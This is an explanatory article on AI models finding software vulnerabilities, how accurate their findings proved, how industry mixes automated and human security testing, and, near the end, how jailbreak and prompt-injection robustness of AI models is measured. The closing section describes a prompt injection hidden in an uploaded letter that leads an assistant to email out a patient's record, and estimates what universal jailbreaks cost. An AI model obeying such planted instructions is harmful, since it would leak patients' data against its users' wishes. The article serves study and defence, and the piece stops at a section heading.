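1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles logins or reads data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Starting with the highest-rated files, the researchers launch a separate agent for each one. The agent has the source code and a working copy of the program, on a system isolated from the internet. Its prompt amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
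3. The agent reads the code, forms a guess and runs the program to test it, using a debugger if that helps.
4. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with an exploit and instructions for reproducing it.
5. Another agent receives the report and a prompt asking whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

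Giving each agent its own file keeps hundreds of agents from finding the same bug. The ranking saves money, but like human experts' shortcuts, it can leave a flaw undiscovered in code that looks unpromising.

The agent in step 5 runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the report, so it may repeat the same mistake. This matters less for memory errors, because a sanitizer can confirm them. All 112 Firefox bugs that the researchers sent to Mozilla, found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so this record is little evidence of how reliable the models are on other kinds of flaw.

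The models also find other kinds of flaws. Most of the flaws Anthropic has published are memory errors, but one in Gitea, a program for hosting code, let someone with a key to one project take data from another, much like the flaw in the clinic's patient records.

### The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and people often use it to run firewalls. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

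The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. A computer receiving data over TCP acknowledges the bytes that have arrived. If some are missing, it can acknowledge later ones separately, so that the sender resends only the gap. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps when it sends data. An attacker could crash it as follows:

1. The attacker receives data from the OpenBSD machine and leaves one gap, so the list has one entry.
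2. The attacker then acknowledges a range of bytes with an absurd starting number. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible, but not the start.
3. Byte numbers have 32 bits and return to 0 after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. This works only if they are less than about 2.1 billion apart. With a start roughly that far away, the range seemed to begin both before the gap and after every byte acknowledged so far.
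4. Because the range seemed to begin before the gap and cover it, OpenBSD deleted the gap. The list was now empty.
5. Because the range also seemed to begin after everything acknowledged so far, OpenBSD tried to attach a new gap to the last entry in the list. There was no last entry, so it wrote to an invalid address and crashed.

OpenBSD (2026) fixed the flaw in March with two checks. One rejects a range that starts too early, and the other makes sure the list has an entry before the code adds to it. The old code included an incorrect comment that the last entry always existed.

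Carlini and colleagues call this the most critical vulnerability they found in OpenBSD. The OpenBSD developers labelled their patch a "reliability fix", and Plura writes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the crash has probably never happened in practice. The flaw gives an attacker no access to data, but repeatedly crashing a firewall could cut an organisation off from the internet.

The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, the average cost was under $500 per finding, before anyone outside the research team had checked them.

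### From vulnerabilities to exploits

Mythos Preview's biggest improvement over Opus 4.6 was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. After Mozilla patched them, Carlini and colleagues tested whether each model could exploit them in the unpatched version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which is often a step towards a working exploit.

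The 181 successes came from repeated attempts on the same set of flaws, not from 181 different vulnerabilities. Taking over the JavaScript engine is only part of an attack on a modern browser, which keeps that engine in a sandbox to limit the damage. In a separate case, Mythos Preview got past these protections by combining four vulnerabilities.

In a broader test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash in each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

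Mythos Preview couldn't exploit every vulnerability it found. It found a way to write outside the permitted memory in a program that runs virtual machines, but failed to turn this into a working exploit.

### Big Sleep and later systems

Google began using language models to look for vulnerabilities in 2024. Its AI agent Big Sleep, built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, had found its first real-world vulnerability by that November, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In July 2025, The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* described a critical flaw that Big Sleep had found in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google said that only attackers had known about the flaw before Big Sleep found it.

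Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. Google regularly uses both on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. If the 25% is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the two tools found about 66 between them, and a team using only Big Sleep would have missed about 21.

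This method tends to underestimate the overlap, probably in part because once a developer fixes a flaw that one tool found, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see which ones each approach could have found, and estimated the overlap at about 60%. Even with that much overlap, each approach would miss many flaws, and Groß recommends using both. V8 is also an unusually hard target for a newcomer, because Google had already fuzzed it for years.

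AI may also be changing which vulnerabilities people find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports measurable changes in the pace of discovery and the types of flaw found. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, highlights the report's finding that vulnerabilities discovered with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This could reflect what the models are good at, but it could also be because people tend to point them at important programs and ask for serious flaws.

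Anthropic has since released stronger models. In October 2026, it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on security work. The Firefox and OpenBSD results from April probably understate what the best models could do by December.

### How many findings were real

The spectacular examples don't show how often the models were wrong. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay published shortly after the announcement, security writer Schneier and David Lie called the published cases a "highlight reel" and noted that nobody outside Anthropic knew the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. Researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real bug but also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. Sun and colleagues found much the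 same with web vulnerabilities.

In May, Anthropic released some of the missing figures in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
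|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

A precision of 90.6% is very good for a tool examining unfamiliar code. Anthropic used the 62.4% figure to estimate that the 6,202 findings include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unreviewed findings are as accurate as the reviewed ones, which may not be true if the reviewers received the most promising ones first.

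The totals have grown a lot since then. The May figures for reports and patches come from a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, who copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come directly from the dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Share of reviewed findings that were real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
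| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The two precision figures aren't directly comparable, because the May figure covers only findings the model had rated high or critical, while the November figure covers every severity. Reviewers had checked only 17% of the candidates by November, so Schneier's question about the unfiltered output is still only partly answered.

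The 94.2% also does not apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without review by an outside firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

The definition of a real finding is also generous. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the count includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the code. A maintainer might reasonably say that such a bug, though real, isn't a vulnerability.

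### Why severity ratings disagree

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, compared the model's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings. He used the disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Among findings with both ratings, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

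Anthropic's own comparisons look much better. In April, its contractors gave the same severity rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. In November, outside firms did so on 88.0% of 1,868.

Selection explains part of the difference. Suppose a model rates 1,000 real vulnerabilities, of which 200 are severe, and classifies 90% of each group correctly. It will label 180 of the severe ones as severe, but also 80 of the other 800. Only 69% of these 260 findings will be severe, even though the model was right 90% of the time. Anyone who reviews only these 260 will think the model overrates severity.

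These invented numbers are close to the real ones from May. The model rated 27% of its findings high or critical, and of those that reviewers confirmed as real, 69% kept that rating. Most of the findings that maintainers rated were also ones the model had given high severity ratings, because Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws.

The 88.0% figure probably overstates how often the firms agree with the model, because the November comparison covers only findings on the ledger. It includes just 57 findings that the model had rated high or critical and a firm had lowered to medium or low, but reviewers had already lowered 493 by May. Most of those apparently never reached the ledger, probably because Anthropic was reporting severe findings first.

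Severity ratings also depend on who reviews the finding. Maintainers often have their own severity rules, which the model isn't given, and they know how people use the software. According to Anthropic, the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than the model's because the firms take some of this context into account.

Neither group of reviewers is entirely neutral. Anthropic hires the firms, and a maintainer may prefer a lower rating because a critical flaw means urgent work and bad publicity. Maintainers' ratings also come mostly from published security advisories, so they exist for only a small share of the findings. It would help if both groups rated the same sample of findings without seeing the model's ratings.

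### What a withdrawn finding means

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim about how many findings were real. When he examined the ledger, 202 of its 2,736 entries were marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. More withdrawals than fixes looked hard to reconcile with the 91.4% precision Anthropic was reporting at the time.

However, a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the finding was false. The ledger identifies each finding by a hash, a short code calculated from its details. If somebody edits those details, the finding gets a new hash and a new entry, and the old entry counts as withdrawn. Anthropic also withdraws findings that duplicate a known issue. Even if all 245 withdrawn findings had been false alarms, they would have made up 9% of the ledger, about the share expected at a precision of 91.4%. More false alarms may have appeared later, though, because maintainers hadn't finished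 checking most of the reports.

It is harder to explain why Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched vulnerabilities when the ledger marked only 202 as fixed, or why their counts of public advisories differed. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to help with the ledger and didn't review the result carefully enough.

Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, were lower in its November update than in October's. The company had discovered that many of its reports duplicated its own other reports, and it stopped counting the duplicates. Some maintainers had therefore received reports of the same flaw more than once, and the May total of 1,596 may also be somewhat too high.

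### Five reports about curl

The data-transfer program curl runs on more than 20 billion devices and systems. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. The access was delayed, so someone else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results in May 2026.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI model's search of curl's source code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The model also reported about twenty bugs that it hadn't classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found these well explained, with hardly any false alarms.

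One in five is much worse than the precision Anthropic reported in the same month. If each report had independently had a 90.6% chance of being real, the chance of at most one real report out of five would have been about 1 in 2,800. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are several better ones:

- **Definitions:** Under Anthropic's rules, a firm might have counted some of the four rejected reports as real bugs that the maintainer wouldn't fix.
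- **Verification:** The search found no memory errors in curl, so there was no crash to confirm the findings. The agents checked each claim by reading the source code again, which can't show whether curl's developers consider a behaviour acceptable.
- **The target:** Curl had already been through years of fuzzing and static analysis, several paid audits and several other AI tools. When few real flaws remain, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real findings.

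Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, because he saw no sign that it was much better than the AI tools he had already used. Three of those, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. A fair comparison would require running every tool on the same old version of curl.

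But he considers AI analyzers in general significantly better than traditional ones. They can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does, as in OpenBSD's list of gaps. They can also compare the code with a network protocol's specification, detect misuse of another project's library, and check code for systems on which the curl team can't run its usual tools. He writes that so far they have found only new instances of familiar kinds of error.

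### Poor AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

A year earlier, AI had mostly been a nuisance for the curl project. People hoping for a bounty submitted chatbot-written vulnerability reports that looked professional but described flaws that didn't exist. Maintainers call such reports "slop".

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to curl were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At about two reports a week, curl had received about 50 by early July, including two or three real vulnerabilities. The other 75% or so were neither obvious slop nor genuine. Stenberg suspected AI in many of those too, but some were probably ordinary human mistakes.

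A person can generate a slop report in a minute, but a maintainer may need hours to show that it is wrong. At a precision of 5%, the curl team had to examine 20 reports for each real vulnerability, and it couldn't skip any of them because any one might have been serious.

Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The flood of bad reports led curl to end its bug bounty in January 2026. The programme had previously worked well, paying more than $90,000 for 81 genuine security problems since 2019, or roughly $1,100 each.

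By May 2026, Stenberg was describing a change: many high-quality security reports were coming from researchers who used AI effectively. Better models probably helped, and ending the bounty removed the reward for careless guesses. Good reports still take up maintainers' time, because they have to patch a real vulnerability as well as reply to the report.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

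Anthropic describes human work as the bottleneck. Someone has to reproduce each finding, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design, test and release a patch. High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs that Anthropic had reported. Schneier (2026) found this strange, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data". He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In April, he had pointed out that Aisle, the company behind one of curl's AI tools, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper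 models. However, finding a known vulnerability again is easier than discovering it, particularly if the researchers already know which code to examine.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the whole system was overloaded.

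Later figures suggest that the 90-day window was only a small part of the explanation. That window had closed by late August for every report made by May 22, but Garrity found only 421 patches on the dashboard soon afterwards. Even if all 421 fixed flaws from the first 1,596 reports, about three quarters of those reports still had no known patch. Unannounced fixes, duplicates and false alarms would reduce that share, but probably not enough to eliminate the backlog.

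The backlog grew between Garrity's analysis and November 2, as the number of candidates rose by almost 12,000 and the number of known patches by 208. Most of those candidates are unreviewed. Many may be minor, but someone has to review them to tell which.

Companies that fix their own code seem to handle reported vulnerabilities better than volunteers do. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. These companies have paid staff, and the people who receive a finding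 can usually change the code themselves.

Others can find a flaw while it waits for triage. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If researchers can find the same flaw independently, attackers probably can too. Google has already identified an attacker who planned to use a zero-day exploit on a large scale, and Google believes the exploit was developed with AI.

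## How the security industry combines automated and human testing

Attackers can find a flaw at any time until it is fixed, so companies schedule each kind of test largely by how often they can afford to run it. Automated tools check every code change, human testers examine the finished system occasionally, and bug bounties let outsiders search all year. Several industries now require some version of this mix, though most of the rules predate the experiments comparing the methods.

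### The usual sequence

If the clinic followed the usual sequence, its testing might look like this:

| When | Method | A flaw it could find |
|---|---|---|
| At every code change | Static analyzer | SQL injection in the surname search |
| Every day | Fuzzer | A memory error in the image library |
| Every week to every three months | Network and web scanners | An unpatched copy of OpenSSL |
| Once a year and after major changes | Penetration test | The patient-record flaw |
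| All year | Bug bounty | A flaw that depends on a trick the hired tester didn't know |

This order saves money. A static analyzer costs very little to rerun, and a programmer can fix a mistake most easily just after making it. If tools have already removed the simple injection flaws, the clinic doesn't have to pay a tester by the hour to write them up. The bounty comes last because the clinic pays for each valid report and doesn't want to pay for flaws that a free scanner could find.

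The interval between tests also affects how long a flaw stays undiscovered. If a test takes place every *T* days and has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw each time, then

average wait = *T* × (1/*p* − ½)

With *p* = 0.5, a yearly penetration test would take a year and a half on average to find the flaw, and a daily scan would take a day and a half. But the formula assumes that each test is independent of the earlier ones. A scanner with no rule for the flaw has a *p* of zero however often it runs, and a tester who returns every year may keep missing it.

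Many companies leave gaps between security tests. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 security and engineering leaders in the US and UK. It found that 68% of their organisations release code at least daily, while 47% go more than a month between full penetration tests of even their most frequently tested application. Between tests, 42% accept the risk and release code without additional security checks. Intruder, the security company that ran the survey, sells automated testing and benefits if buyers worry about these gaps, but the difference between release and testing schedules is plausible.

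### Turning a find into a rule

Nobody should have to find the same flaw by hand twice. After the clinic's tester reports the patient-record flaw, a programmer can fix it and add a regression test, a small program that checks whether an old flaw has come back:

```
log_in("test_patient_1")
response = open_page("/records/1042")    # belongs to test_patient_2
assert response == "access denied"
```

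The last line raises an alarm if the server returns anything except a refusal. The tester has supplied the oracle that a scanner lacked, which is a rule for telling whether the response is correct. The clinic can run this test on every code change for years.

But this test covers only one page, and the same mistake may exist on the invoice page. The programmer could extend the test to every address that contains a record number. She could also write a static-analysis rule to flag any function that loads a record without checking its owner. That rule would raise some false alarms, for example on a function that prepares a doctor's daily list. It may be better to rewrite the function that loads records so that it always checks the owner, which leaves programmers much less room to repeat the mistake.

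Heartbleed led to new rules in much the same way. The analyzer Coverity missed the flaw because it could not detect that a length in the message came from an attacker. Coverity's engineers then noticed that OpenSSL reversed the order of the length's bytes, as programs usually do with numbers that arrive over a network. They added a rule that treats numbers handled this way as untrusted, which let the analyzer find Heartbleed. Makers of network scanners also turned the malformed request that triggers Heartbleed into a check that anyone could run without understanding the flaw.

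People can also make a fuzzer more useful by fixing the flaws it finds. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes how an analyst found Stagefright, a set of serious vulnerabilities in Android's media library. He gave the fuzzer AFL some starting files, fixed the flaws it found and ran it again. Each round of repairs let AFL get past the easy crashes and reach flaws deeper in the code. Google eventually had to rewrite the library.

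### People as helpers to an automated system

In the Stagefright search, a person planned the work and a tool carried it out. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues reversed these roles in HaCRS, a modified version of Mechanical Phish, which competed in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. HaCRS runs a fuzzer and symbolic execution on its own, and prompts people for help when it stops reaching new code.

The helpers needed no knowledge of security. Each saw a short description of a program, records of earlier sessions and a window for typing commands. Their task was to make the program do something it hadn't done before. HaCRS also gave them hints by listing messages that the program contained but had not yet displayed, such as "YOU WIN!!!". It then gave the helpers' inputs to the fuzzer as seeds.

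The researchers tested HaCRS on 85 programs from DARPA's contest, each with at least one known vulnerability. The helpers were roughly 300 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and five computer science students.

| Who or what generated the inputs | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
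| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

Adding people to the fully automated system raised the number of crashed programs from 36 to 56. People working without automation reached more code than the fuzzer did but crashed only one program. They were good at reaching new parts of a program, where the fuzzer could then find crashes.

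One program took pizza orders and required customers to choose the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. People know how to order a pizza, and they reached 52% of the code, compared with 19% for the automated methods. Another program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words. Its memory overflowed if a user entered enough near-misses, such as misspellings of those words. Human helpers used the program's gloomy startup message to guess what kinds of words it might reject. AFL found the flaw within an hour when it started from their inputs, but found nothing in an hour when it started from inputs produced by symbolic execution, although those had reached about as much of the code.

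The team spent about $2,000 on help from Mechanical Turk workers across all its experiments, or at most $100 for each of the 20 extra programs, not counting computers or the researchers' time.

The HaCRS study used only programs that people could operate by typing text, which excluded most of DARPA's 250 programs. Untrained helpers would have had much more trouble writing a video file by hand. Language models can now supply the kind of everyday knowledge those helpers contributed, and most finalists in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used them to help generate inputs. The HaCRS results are good evidence that a fuzzer benefits from inputs that make sense to a user, but weaker evidence that a person still has to write them.

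### When the mix became a requirement

Microsoft adopted a combined process early. After a series of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates told employees in 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and in 2004 the company made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most of its products. Programmers had to run static analyzers and fuzzers, and a separate security team reviewed each product before release. When Microsoft published a simplified version of the process in 2010, it warned that static analysis alone is generally not enough to replace manual code review, but it listed manual review and penetration testing as optional, mainly for software with critical uses.

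In a 2005 account of Microsoft's new development process, the company's Steve Lipner and Michael Howard reported that Windows Server 2003 had fewer than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000. But the process also included training, design reviews and turning off features by default, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from testing, let alone from combining tools with people.

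The payment-card industry made scans and penetration tests separate duties. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008), a company's own staff may do the penetration test if they have the experience, but not if they work for the managers of the systems being tested. A firewall administrator, for example, shouldn't test the firewall. If the testers get in, the company has to fix the flaw and repeat the test until they can't get in.

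The current version of the standard still requires quarterly scans and yearly penetration tests, with extra penetration tests after significant changes. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a company must fix every vulnerability that scores above 3.9 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, to pass an external scan. Many companies also separate their card systems from the rest of the network. Merchants must test this separation once a year, and firms that handle card data for others must test it every six months, according to Blaze, which sells such tests.

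PCI SSC's 2008 document gives no reason for choosing one year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) explains a similar difference in another rule, on how often a company must confirm which of its systems the standard covers. Firms that serve other businesses must do this more often because their networks tend to be larger and to change more. This is a good reason for a shorter interval, but not for six months in particular. The US government's programme for approving cloud services requires monthly scans, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, so the exact intervals look like conventions.

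NIST's 2008 guide recommends combining testing techniques because each has limits and none gives a complete picture. For example, NIST points out that scanners depend on databases of known flaws and that manual work is slow. NIST deliberately doesn't specify which techniques to use in which circumstances. The US law cited in the guide required federal agencies to test their security at least once a year, and more often where the risk was higher.

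OWASP changed its position on how to divide the work between tools and people. In the first edition of its *Application Security Verification Standard*, published in 2009, the lowest level required automated scans of the running application and its code, and the next level added manual testing and code review. By version 4, in 2019, the levels depended on how much protection an application needed. In that version, OWASP encourages the use of tools but says they can't complete the verification alone. It also discourages testing without source code or documentation because such tests have missed critical flaws for more than 30 years, a claim based on experience rather than measurement.

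European banks have to meet a more demanding rule. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for threat-led testing modelled on earlier British and Dutch programmes. Specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems, and only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together.

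Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, using suitable methods such as scans, code reviews and penetration tests. Institutions that regulators select must also undergo a threat-led test, normally every three years, that includes at least 12 weeks of active attack. The largest banks must hire outside testers for it.

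A threat-led test can't replace the bank's yearly tests, because it tests whether the bank would notice an attack and stop it. NIST warns that covert tests don't try to identify every vulnerability, and that testers normally get in through the most basic ones. A team that gets in on the first day by guessing a password may never look at the payment system's code.

Most of these rules predate the experiments. Austin and Williams published their first comparison in 2011, and the four methods later used on OpenMRS found mostly different vulnerabilities. Those results support using several methods but provide no evidence about how often to run each one.

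### Penetration tests that amount to a scan

A company that needs a penetration test to pass an audit may care more about the report than about the test. It also can't easily tell a thorough test from a superficial one by the number of findings. This tempts cheap providers to run a scanner, tidy up the output and call it a penetration test.

The early card rules did little to prevent this. In 2008, PCI SSC recommended that companies document their methods and results, but it had no reporting requirements for penetration tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, people debated for years how to conduct a test that satisfies the standard, until PCI SSC published more detailed guidance in 2015. Edgescan, which sells both scans and tests, says a test isn't adequate if it only exploits vulnerabilities a scan has already identified. To meet Edgescan's criterion, the clinic's tester would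 have to look for flaws like the patient-record one, which wouldn't appear in the scan results.

A buyer can check for this by asking which accounts the testers used, which attacks failed and how to reproduce each finding. Buyers seem to want the same information about AI systems. In Intruder's survey, 25% of respondents said they would lose the most trust in an AI system if they could not see what it had tested, and 21% said they would if it gave no reproducible proof.

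### Whether AI agents can replace routine tests

An AI agent may already be a better purchase than any penetration test that is little more than a scan. The agent can try to exploit the vulnerabilities it finds, and a company can run it after every major release instead of once a year. On a university network, the AI agent ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals but made more false reports than they did. In Intruder's survey, 55% of organisations already used AI penetration testing across their systems and another 36% had tried it.

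Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports on a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests done by people. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. In the survey, 47% preferred a mix of AI and people, and 78% said that fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities.

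The headline overstates the result, because a company can trust an AI tool and still not want to rely on it alone. The two surveys are compatible if most companies that use AI testing also use human testers. In Cobalt's figures, the share using automation for low-risk systems rose 22 percentage points to 47%. Both companies asked questions that suited their products, so the surveys are better evidence of what buyers do than of how well any method works.

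HackerOne, which earns money from bug bounties and other testing, argues that people keep an advantage over AI in finding flaws that depend on how a business operates. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, gives the example of a refund process that someone can abuse. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 72% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed called such flaws their fastest-growing category. Sprague declined to predict how long the advantage would last.

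Her argument only partly fits the clinic's patient-record flaw. An agent with two patient accounts and a written list of who may see what could test every page in an afternoon. Getting that list is often the hard part, because the rules may be unwritten and known only to the receptionists and doctors. A person may have to ask them once, but may not need to repeat the test every year.

Sprague also argues that bounty hunters who all use the same AI models will share blind spots (*AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but GPT-5 performed very differently inside ARTEMIS and CyAgent, so hunters who build different systems around one model may still find different flaws.

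Bug bounty programs are already changing. In 2025, AI agents submitted more than 560 valid reports through HackerOne, with a success rate of 49%, according to SecurityBrief US. HackerOne described their findings as mostly surface-level. Sprague expects companies to pay less for routine findings as their own tools get better at detecting them, but total payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. GitHub has split its program into a public and a private one after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

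Outside the companies' surveys, a review of 111 studies found that AI agents lose track of passwords, login sessions and routes through a network between the stages of an attack (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). An agent with this problem might find a password on one machine and never try it on the next. ARTEMIS had a similar weakness, since it tended to report a finding and move on. But many of the studies must have used older models, and Claude Mythos has since completed a simulated 32-step attack, so newer agents probably lose track less often.

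Companies that run threat-led tests use AI widely but keep it under close control. In a survey of 26 providers by CREST, which accredits testing companies, 81% used AI beyond experiments, most often to write reports. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests by itself (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*). Their main worries were that AI might go outside the agreed scope or expose a client's data. Respondents to Intruder's survey gave similar answers, and only about a quarter named the quality of AI testing as a major barrier.

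If a person has to authorise each step of a threat-led test, the attack slows down, and the bank's defenders get more time to notice it than a real attacker might give them. CREST therefore recommends that testers record such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions.

Auditors could have a large influence on whether companies keep hiring human testers. In Intruder's survey, 28% of leaders said a major barrier was doubt about whether auditors and regulators would accept AI reports. PCI SSC invited comments on its current standard in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. If a later version accepts tests run entirely by AI, companies that buy a yearly test only to pass the audit will have little reason to hire a person.

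## What this experience implies for claims that an AI model resists attack

A penetration test report can list few findings because the website is secure or because the test was weak. Tests of AI models have the same problem, because a model that nobody attacked seriously can look as safe as one that withstood attacks by experts.

Suppose the clinic adds an AI assistant to its website to answer patients' questions and read the letters they upload. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a poison. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an uploaded letter, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for, like emailing out a patient's record. Red-teaming is an authorised search for such failures.

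### What a robustness claim says

A robustness claim describes how well a model and its safeguards resist these attacks. Developers and outside testers express it in different units:

- **A refusal rate:** OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **An amount of effort:** In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company says it expects the model's cybersecurity filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.
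- **A price:** Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate what an attacker with their automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in a subject such as explosives. The price was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the likely cost of finding one, if it exists, above $14,000.

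A refusal rate can make a model seem safer than it is, because an attacker can keep rewording a request and needs only one success. If each rewording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters and monitoring behind the refusals.

A claim that a model resists attack also applies only to the kinds of request tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

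### How programs and people attack a model

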